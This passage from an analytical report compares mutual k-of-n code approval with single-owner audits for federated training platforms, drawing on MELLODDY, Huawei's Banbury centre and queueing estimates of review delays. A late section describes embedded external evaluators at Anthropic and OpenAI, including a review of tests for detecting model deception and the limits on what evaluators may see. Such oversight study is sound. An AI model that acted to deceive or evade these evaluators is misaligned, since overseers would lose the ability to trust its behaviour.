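| Three named partners, working in parallel | 9.2 | 25% |
| Three named partners, one after another | 15 | 8% |

Accepting approvals from any three of the ten partners, instead of three particular ones, cuts the wait by four-fifths. The saving is smaller if few partners have the right expertise. If only four of them employ someone who understands secure aggregation, getting three approvals from those four takes 5.4 days.

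Rework adds more. If each of three reviewers independently asks for it 20% of the time, all three accept a version with probability 0.8³, or 51%. If the odds stay the same for every new version, a change needs 1 ÷ 0.512 = 1.95 rounds on average, so about two. This raises the wait for any three approvals from 1.7 days to 3.3, before counting the author's own work. With six reviewers, a change needs 3.8 rounds and waits 16 days. Doubling the threshold therefore makes the wait about five times as long. (That is probably too pessimistic, since reviewers tend to read a second version faster and object to less of it.)

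Installation can take almost as long as approval. On a platform like MELLODDY's, training can't start until all ten sites are ready. If each site needs one working day on average to install a change, with the same kind of randomness, the slowest of the ten takes 2.9 days on average. If the author takes one day per revision, a change that needs any three approvals takes about seven working days from submission to the last installation.

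### Measured review times

Five days is a plausible average for engineers who review code alongside other work. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of people who write software for research, most respondents got a first response within a week, but many waited four to seven days.

Busy software projects approve changes much faster. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) examined vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median accepted change took 1.04 days to merge in vLLM and 0.62 days in SGLang. But one in ten took more than 16.8 days in vLLM and 14.3 in SGLang, which is 16 and 23 times the median. Under the exponential model, the slowest tenth would start at only 3.3 times the median. Partners who plan a training run around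 the average wait will sometimes face a much longer delay.

Training software offers a closer comparison. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) covers seven open-source frameworks for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Accepted changes that added a new training method were open for a median of 6.5 days, with medians for individual frameworks ranging from less than a day to 17 days. In the two fastest frameworks, slime and OpenRLHF, these changes mostly came from people who had already merged code there. Contributors revised 49 of the 88 accepted changes (56%), close to the 49% that would need rework in the model.

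The median of 6.5 days covers only the changes that succeeded. Pan also found 28 proposed changes for methods that no framework had adopted, and 17 of them were still open after a median of 196 days. Similarly, *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee et al., 2026) found that 69.7% of sampled discussions about Linux's memory management got a first reply within five hours, yet 53.2% of the proposed patches got no review, though some of those patches probably belonged to a series that developers discussed as a whole. Lin and colleagues blame a shortage of experts, and a training platform could easily have the same shortage.

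Older figures from single companies are lower still. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites a median of under four hours at Google and between 14.7 and 20.8 hours for Chrome, Android, AMD and three Microsoft products. Partners are unlikely to match those times, because reviewers at those companies usually work on the code every day, unlike a security expert at a drug company.

### Whether AI has lengthened the queues

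*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. After adjusting for size, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month.

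The slowest tenth of changes with written human comments took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026. The company coped largely by cutting the share of changes with any human review from 89% to 68%. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but partners could learn little from that about data leaks, which can go unnoticed.

Murphy-Hill found similar pressure at Microsoft, where 56% of developers thought keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived and 22% thought it had become easier.

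In public projects, changes from AI agents have merged faster than human ones, possibly partly because fewer of them are reviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes had a lower median time to merge in every month studied, but that fewer of them got any review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging for every agent it examined. When people do review AI-written code, they may need more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

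Approval time also varies with the tool that wrote the change. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that accepted changes from GitHub Copilot took a median of 17.2 hours, compared with 3.9 hours for human-written ones. OpenAI's Codex was much faster than either.

AI-written code has probably lengthened review queues wherever people still read it. On a platform that requires three approvals for every change, reviewers can't skip the reading, so more code will mean longer waits. A small increase in requests can double the response time. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, a reviewer who can handle five requests a week takes an average of one week to answer each when four arrive per week, and two weeks when four and a half arrive.

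### Repairs to known flaws also wait

Slow approval leaves known flaws open for longer. Sending out a fix for review also shows reviewers at every partner where the flaw is, and one of them might exploit it before the fix goes live.

Review isn't always the slowest part of a repair. *SoK* (2026) measured the time from crash report to confirmed fix for 3,371 Linux kernel bugs. On average, 51% of that time passed before anyone posted a patch. Review and acceptance took 11%, visible revisions took 4%, and automated confirmation of the fix took most of the rest. Faster approval could have saved at most about 15% of the total time. Approval might take a much larger share on a shared training platform, because an engineer may write a repair in a day and then wait a week for reviewers and installations.

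Extra approvals can therefore make a platform less safe. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting a known leak, and 5% of repairs contain an equally harmful new flaw. Waiting for six approvals instead of three takes 2.5 days longer, which adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk. At the detection rates given earlier for independent reviewers, the three extra reviewers raise the chance of finding a new flaw from 66% to 88%. Since only 5% of repairs have such a flaw, they remove only about 1.1 points of risk. Three approvals are the better choice here, unless the partners stop training while they wait, which removes most of the daily risk but leaves the reserved machines idle.

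### Remedies and what they give up

Small changes are quicker to approve. Kudrjavets and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to accept a change immediately if it added fewer than 18 lines. The rate of immediate acceptance fell as changes grew, but rose again above about 180 lines, perhaps because reviewers were approving very large changes without examining them closely. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also cites evidence that reviewers find fewer defects in large changes. But splitting a change multiplies the approvals it needs, and an attacker could spread a harmful change over several pieces that each look harmless, so partners should review the combined result before each training run.

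Authors can save reviewers time by preparing their changes better. Among the remedies unrelated to AI review that Murphy-Hill asked about, developers most often picked self-review before submission (27%) and more explanation of the author's intent (26%) as one of their two most helpful. Only 11% picked limits on size or complexity, but only 18% had seen such limits in use, so developers who had seen them seem to have liked them nearly as much as the top two remedies. These figures reflect developers' opinions rather than measurements of time saved.

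An AI reviewer can start a first pass within minutes; in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), such reviews typically began one to five minutes after submission. If fixing the obvious problems first cut each partner's chance of asking for rework from 20% to 10%, the average number of review rounds would fall from 1.95 to 1.37. But partners may read less carefully if they know a machine has already checked the code.

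Batching five related changes lets reviewers read them in one sitting, and each site installs once instead of five times. However, finished changes have to wait for the rest of the batch. If each change has a 51% chance of passing the first time, the whole batch has only a 3.5% chance, unless the partners can drop any change that fails and approve the others.

Sorting changes into tiers by risk lets reviewers spend their time on risky code, provided that no risky change is put in the wrong tier. Mojaloop, an open-source payments platform, lets one code owner approve changes it considers non-consequential. Mojaloop's *Technical Design Review & Code Review* lists "optimising smaller algorithms" as an example, though it urges caution with any optimisation. On a training platform, reusing old masks to speed up the masking code would be a small optimisation with serious consequences.

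A deadline works only if something happens when it expires. Sending the request to a stand-in is safer than treating silence as approval, which would be reckless. If partners take an average of five working days to respond, each has a 55% chance of not having answered after three, so with a three-day deadline most approvals could come from people who hadn't opened the change.

Partners can also give each reviewer a permanent stand-in and accept the decision of whichever one responds first. If their response times are independent, the average wait falls from five days to 2.5 for one partner, and from 9.2 days to 4.6 for three named partners. Every partner must then train and pay two people, and the stand-in may know the code less well.

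A scheduled call can remove most of the waiting. It helped OpenMined's pilot with Anthropic finish in under half an hour. But reviewers on a call may follow whoever speaks first, so they should write down their findings beforehand.

Some ways of speeding up approval would defeat the purpose of mutual review. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that reviews finish sooner when the reviewers are few, work in the same team and place, and have usually agreed in the past. Mutual review deliberately brings in people from different organisations who may disagree.

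Partners may even want a minimum wait, because if a change goes live at the third approval, a later objection comes too late to stop it. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) studied changes in OpenStack and Qt on which reviewers disagreed, and in 70% of them the favourable votes came before the unfavourable ones. According to OpenStack's *Code Reviews*, its networking team waits at least three days after a core reviewer first reviews a design before approving it. In the model, four or five of the ten partners would have answered by then.

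After MELLODDY's five-week audit before each run, reviewers had only late repairs left to check. Freezing new features after the audit limits the number of later changes, but improvements then have to wait for the next cycle. Auditors can avoid a freeze by checking each change during development and examining the whole platform at the end, though the platform then keeps changing while they work. Sigma Prime sells this service, called *Rolling Commit Reviews*, for projects that can't easily freeze their code.

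### Emergency changes

Partners need a plan for a serious flaw found on a Friday evening, especially if the operator can't install even a security fix without a vote, as under CCF's usual rules. The safest first step is to stop training, and any partner should be able to do that alone. The stop should apply to all partners at once, because if only one leaves, the change can reveal which data were its own.

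A duty rota speeds up emergency repairs more than lowering the threshold to one approval does. With ten partners available, three approvals take 1.7 days on average and one takes half a day. If three duty reviewers each respond in two hours on average, all three approvals arrive in about 3.7 hours. The partners have to pay people to be on call at weekends, but they could limit this to the weeks when training is running.

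OpenStack projects allow exceptions. Fried reports that reviewers in Nova wanted anyone who made an exception to the cross-company rule to record the reason in the review. *Making core teams more accessible* (Faulkner, 2025) proposed that changes to Ironic, which manages physical servers, need reviews from two companies or a short waiting period, but that one review be enough for urgent repairs to the automated testing system. A mistake in a testing system is usually easy to reverse, unlike a data leak.

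If partners still allow emergency deployment with later review, they should notify everyone immediately and stop training if the remaining approvals don't arrive by a set deadline. With ordinary response times, a change would still lack three approvals after two working days about 31% of the time, and after three days about 10% of the time. The partners should also restrict what an emergency change may do. Limiting engineers to switching features off isn't enough, because they could still switch off the masks.

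### Signs that the process is failing

Instant approvals are the easiest warning sign to measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 49% of accepted performance fixes from AI agents were merged within an hour. That may be reasonable for a two-line change, but nobody can properly check 400 lines of aggregation code in three minutes. Partners can compare the time each reviewer takes with the length of the change, and count approvals without a written comment. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

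The median change at the same company grew from 35 lines to 61. This suggests that developers are combining changes to avoid the review queue, although the increase may instead come from AI tools writing longer code.

Frequent emergency changes suggest that authors are using the emergency process to avoid waiting for normal approval. The partners should record how many changes use it, who requests them, and whether the later reviews finish on time. If the same kind of repair keeps qualifying as an emergency, it probably needs its own review tier.

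A falling average wait can be misleading. The slowest tenth of all changes at He and colleagues' company became faster in early 2026, but only because more of them bypassed a full human review. Partners should measure the wait separately for each tier and include changes that are still waiting, because the average time to approval leaves out proposals that nobody ever answers.

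## Comparison with auditing a platform that one organisation owns

Most of the waiting for approval disappears if one organisation owns the platform and can change its code without asking anybody. The other participants then depend on the owner's care and on what outsiders find when they inspect its work.

### How a single-owner audit works

On a platform that one organisation owns, the owner's engineers write a change, a colleague reads it if the company's rules require that, and the change can go live the same day. Outsiders carry out separate reviews. Some inspect at intervals, as cirosec did before each MELLODDY run, and others issue certificates. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation manages information security in line with an international standard. It normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between, and it covers how the organisation works, so it can stay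 valid through hundreds of changes to the code. Some outsiders now work on site at AI companies for weeks or months.

Periodic audits give a bad change time to do harm before anyone finds it. If auditors visit once a year and a bad change is equally likely to go live on any day, it will have been running for six months on average when they next arrive. If they have an even chance of spotting it at each visit, it will run for 18 months on average before they find it. Monthly visits would cut that to a month and a half, but only if each were as thorough as the yearly one.

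How much it matters that an auditor finds a harmful change late depends on the kind of harm. If the change makes the joint model slightly worse, it does a little damage every month, so an auditor who finds it after six months still prevents the rest. But if the change copies out a hospital's records, all the damage may be done on the first night, too early for a later audit to prevent any of it.

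| | Mutual review | Single-owner audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a change | Partners, by withholding approval | The owner; participants can only leave |
| When outsiders see a change | Before it goes live | Usually afterwards |
| What inspectors see | All the shared code | What the owner agrees to show |
| Whose interests inspectors have | Those of an employer with data at stake | Those of a paid firm, a non-profit or a government |
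| Time for an ordinary change | About a week on the earlier estimates | Hours |
| Cost | Rises with the number of changes | Rises with the number and length of inspections |
| Expertise | Knows the data and the science, may lack security specialists | Knows security, may lack the science |
| Who answers for a failure | Unclear unless a contract settles it | Mainly the owner |

### The differences that matter most

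An auditor who finds a leak reports it, and the owner decides what to do about it. This works well if the leak would also harm the owner. But a change that lets the owner read each participant's update separately harms everyone except the owner, and only the owner can stop it. Under mutual review, the organisations whose secrets would be exposed can block the change themselves.

The owner also decides how much an auditor may see. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the difficulty as an overlap between the information an AI model's owner wants to hide and the information an evaluator needs. If there is any overlap, one side has to give way. On a shared training platform, the overlap is small because reviewers need the code and partners want to hide their data. A company that owns its platform may want to keep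 the code itself secret, which would make the overlap larger.

Bucknall and colleagues also warn that an owner could have one version of a model tested and release another. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. But the owner assigns these identifiers, and a dishonest one could give two versions the same identifier. A digest would be better, provided that evaluators can also check the digest of the version in use.

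Outside evaluators of AI models can also be short of time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get days instead of weeks. Two of them, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. MELLODDY's five-week audit gave the auditors three weeks for inspection and retesting, with two weeks for repairs in between. Charnock and colleagues distinguish levels of access, from asking a model questions to examining and retraining its internals. Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to overlook a dangerous ability, but it takes more of the owner's staff time and means more information could leak.

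Mutual review costs more than a single-owner audit, but the difference is modest when the platform changes rarely. For a platform with 50 changes a year, each taking four hours to review, three approvals per change take 600 hours. Under single ownership, the owner's staff spend 200 hours reviewing each change once, and two auditors working for three weeks add 240, for a total of 440. The gap in money is narrower than the gap in hours, because auditors usually charge more per hour than an employee costs. With 200 changes a year, mutual review takes 2,400 hours and the single-owner audit 1,040.

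The clearest advantage of a single owner is that responsibility is easier to assign. If its platform leaks patient records, the participants know whom to sue. Under mutual review, one organisation may have written the change, three others approved it and a fifth lost its data. Reviewers may refuse to take part if approving a change makes them liable, but they may sign without reading if it doesn't. A contract could make the organisation that wrote the code responsible for it, and hold reviewers liable only for approving something they hadn't read. Their written findings would then help show whether they had read it.

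### Later drug-industry platforms

*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) reports that several newer drug-industry projects learned a lot from MELLODDY, but it doesn't mention any of them having a rule like MELLODDY's three-company rule.

Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which opened in 2025, is the closest to a platform with a single owner. Other companies can use some of Lilly's models, which predict, for example, how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. In return, they let Lilly train the models on their data through federated learning. More than 600 companies applied, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted about 50 after interviews about the rigour of their science. Lilly chooses the participants, and Amsen describes no role for them in approving code.

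A vote among 50 companies would be hard to organise, and a small biotech firm may not employ anyone who could review code for secure aggregation. Lilly also develops drugs, so a faulty change on its central server could expose a participant's updates to Lilly, a much larger competitor. Many participants probably think the models are worth that risk, but if they can ask for only one outside check, it should be of the central server.

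The AI Structural Biology Network (AISB) is the group of drug companies that trained OpenFold3 on Apheris' software. Apheris, which has no drug data of its own, provides the platform. Each company approves the software for its own environment, so it can veto what runs on its own machines, but there is no joint approval threshold. Apheris' *Model Registry* describes the list of models that users can run on the platform. The list includes Apheris' own models, and users can add others. Users can also compare the source code of different versions, which a change reviewer needs to do, but anyone without access to a model's code has to ask Apheris for it. The page describes no vote among participants.

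A third project, FAITE, is testing whether five companies can train models together on biologic drugs, such as the antibodies used in immunotherapy. Amgen, one of MELLODDY's ten companies, is taking part. Amsen doesn't name FAITE's operator or explain who approves its code. The pilot would be a good time to settle who approves code, since five companies can agree on a rule more easily than a larger group could.

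One of MELLODDY's results may help to explain why a large company would want its own platform. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, told Amsen that companies that put in a lot of data got little out, while those that put in little got more. A company with a lot of data therefore had the most to lose from a leak and the least to gain from the joint model, yet its reviewers counted for no more than anyone else's. An owner can set better terms for itself. (This is a guess about motives, and Lilly gives a different one: it wants better models.)

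### What British inspectors found in Huawei's code

The telecoms industry has a much longer public record of outsiders inspecting one owner's code. British phone networks used a lot of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government worried about spying and sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff could examine its source code. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, oversaw the technical work. From 2014 the centre also had an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy.

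The inspectors were good at finding problems. The Oversight Board wrote in its 2019 annual report that the centre had told phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in the previous year. One release of the software for 4G base stations contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Engineers who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in dozens of others.

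Huawei's programmers were supposed to copy data in memory with safe functions, which check that the data will fit. But in some places the code redefined the name of a safe function so that it called the unsafe one. A reviewer who saw only a line using the safe name would have found nothing wrong. Reviewers of small changes to a training platform could miss problems in the same way if nobody has audited the surrounding code.

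The centre couldn't confirm that the source code it had inspected matched the programs running in British networks, because Huawei's builds weren't reproducible. Huawei used outdated build tools, some of which could produce different files from the same source, and it kept poor track of which components went into which version. More than eight years after the centre opened, the board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Anyone who plans to rely on outside inspection should therefore insist on a reproducible build before inspection starts.

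The inspectors also couldn't make Huawei repair what they found. The board saw no material progress on the problems it had raised a year earlier. Huawei had proposed to spend $2 billion on better software engineering, but the board had seen nothing to make it confident that the plan would succeed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, didn't believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, which looked like the result of bad engineering.

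A phone company could decline a new version of the software, but would then be left with an old version that had known flaws. Its real power was that it could buy from another supplier. The inspectors' findings informed the debate for years, but American sanctions that disrupted Huawei's supply of chips prompted the government's final decision. In July 2020 it ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

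Mutual review would have let the phone companies formally refuse a release, though they might not have had the skill to judge it. The centre's specialists found flaws that most customers would probably have missed, but the arrangement lacked a way to get those flaws fixed.

### Outside assessors at AI laboratories

AI companies write their own training code, own the resulting models and decide when to release them. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Until recently, though, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model can cause serious harm inside the company long before the public can use it. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.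 Apollo Research wanted to do this earlier testing itself, so it wasn't neutral, but its point about timing is sound and is also the main argument for reviewing a change before it goes live.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

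EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

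The power to decide what is sensitive affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks later. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

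OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors can see some of the same material as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

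Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. In a further statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research says that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

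Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff members. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete version of the findings and can also hear disputes.

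Transluce itself says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

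These terms all concern what assessors may see and publish, and none of those described here gives an assessor a vote on whether a training run starts or a change goes live. An assessor who finds something alarming can tell the company, sometimes its board, and eventually the public. That may embarrass the company into acting, but it takes time, and an assessor who wants to return next year depends on the company's goodwill. By contrast, three drug companies that dislike a change to their shared platform don't have to persuade anybody outside the partnership.

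Partners could still borrow from these agreements. An auditor of a shared training platform could publish which access requests the operator refused, and could send every partner the unredacted report even if the public sees a shorter one.

Each outsider with deep access also gives attackers another target. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including stolen login details and access that persists when it shouldn't, and recommends giving evaluators only the access they need and only for a limited time. The list draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the work. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reports that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach its internal data through an entry point that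 METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but calls both incidents near misses.

Mutual review creates fewer new targets for attackers than auditing a platform that one organisation owns, because the partners' engineers already guard data on the shared platform. But it gives attackers more approval keys to steal.

### Testing Flower's case against both extremes

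Flower argues that review by every site wastes effort and is only as strong as its weakest reviewer. It also argues that review by one central authority requires everyone to trust that authority.

The complaint about wasted effort is right if every site reviews everything. If each review takes four hours, reviewing one version of an application at a hundred hospitals would take 400 hours. Under k-of-n approval with a threshold of three, the required reviews take 12 hours regardless of the federation's size. A new hospital can also accept the existing approvals instead of repeating the reviews, which answers Flower's concern about slow onboarding.

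Repeated reviews can be useful, however. If each of a hundred hospitals has an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, at least one is almost certain to find it. About 70 will miss it and run the flawed code unless a hospital that finds the flaw warns the others. Most of the benefit therefore comes from sharing findings, which takes little effort.

The claim about the weakest reviewer holds for the quality of the joint model, because one hospital that runs malicious code can send updates that spoil the result for everyone. It is mostly wrong for confidentiality, as the earlier example with three partners shows. Their updates were 5, 8 and 2, and they sent −42, 29 and 28. Suppose the second partner carelessly runs code that reveals its masks, 40 and 19, to the server. The server now knows that partner's update. It can also remove the 40 from the first partner's message, but that leaves −2,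 which is 5 minus the mask of 7 that the first partner shares with the third. The first partner's update therefore stays hidden unless the third partner runs the bad code too.

A careful partner in a large federation keeps its update secret as long as at least one other partner is also careful and both keep their masks. This protection weakens as other partners fail, because the server can work out the combined update of the careful partners that remain. If only two remain, an attacker who finds a molecule in their combined update can narrow its source to those two companies.

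Flower is also right that one central reviewer concentrates trust. A thief needs only one key, and nobody catches the flaws that reviewer doesn't know to look for. But a central reviewer can be more skilled than the sites it serves. A specialist who finds 70% of flaws does slightly better than three ordinary reviewers who find 66% between them. The Banbury centre was in effect a central reviewer for all of Britain's phone companies. Its weakness was that it couldn't match the source code to the running programs or make the owner act, rather than any lack of skill.

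Flower lets each site choose its own reviewers, but this may not spread trust very far. A hundred hospitals might all choose the same well-known reviewer, who would then become a central authority without anybody having decided on it. Longer lists of reviewers can also increase the risk from stolen keys. If a site trusts five reviewers and accepts a signature from any one of them, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets a usable key is almost 10%. Requiring signatures from two of the five would cut the risk to 0.4%, provided the thefts are independent.

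### When to use each, or both

To choose between auditing and approving each change, participants can start by considering how much harm they could undo if they discovered a bad change the day after it went live. A company that mainly fears a less accurate model could restore the previous version, so a yearly audit and good tests may be enough. A company that fears leaking unpatented molecules could undo very little, so it needs a say before a change reaches its data.

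Mutual review also requires enough reviewers. It suits a small group of organisations that have similar amounts at stake, their own engineers and a modest number of changes to review. A platform like TuneLab, with dozens of participants of very different sizes, would struggle to find reviewers, and its owner would have little reason to give up control. A single owner is also a sensible choice while the software changes every day, as long as nobody has connected confidential data to it yet.

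MELLODDY used both methods. The outside auditor examined the whole platform, and the drug companies' reviewers reviewed late changes that couldn't wait for another five weeks of inspection, repairs and retesting. Unlike Huawei's inspectors and the assessors at AI companies, the auditor worked for clients who could insist on repairs.

An owner who rejects mutual review for the whole platform might accept it for the most dangerous parts. If only five of 50 changes a year affect the masks, the aggregation code or access rights, getting three approvals for each of those five takes 60 hours a year, and the other 45 can go live as quickly as before. The owner could also publish the source code and digest of every new version a week before using it. Participants would have no vote, but they could read the change, or pay someone to read it, and pause training before the new version processed their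 data.

Small hospitals could jointly hire a specialist to read every code change during the year and provide one of the three required approvals. The other two should still come from hospitals, so that neither a careless specialist nor a stolen key is enough to get new code onto systems that hold patient records.
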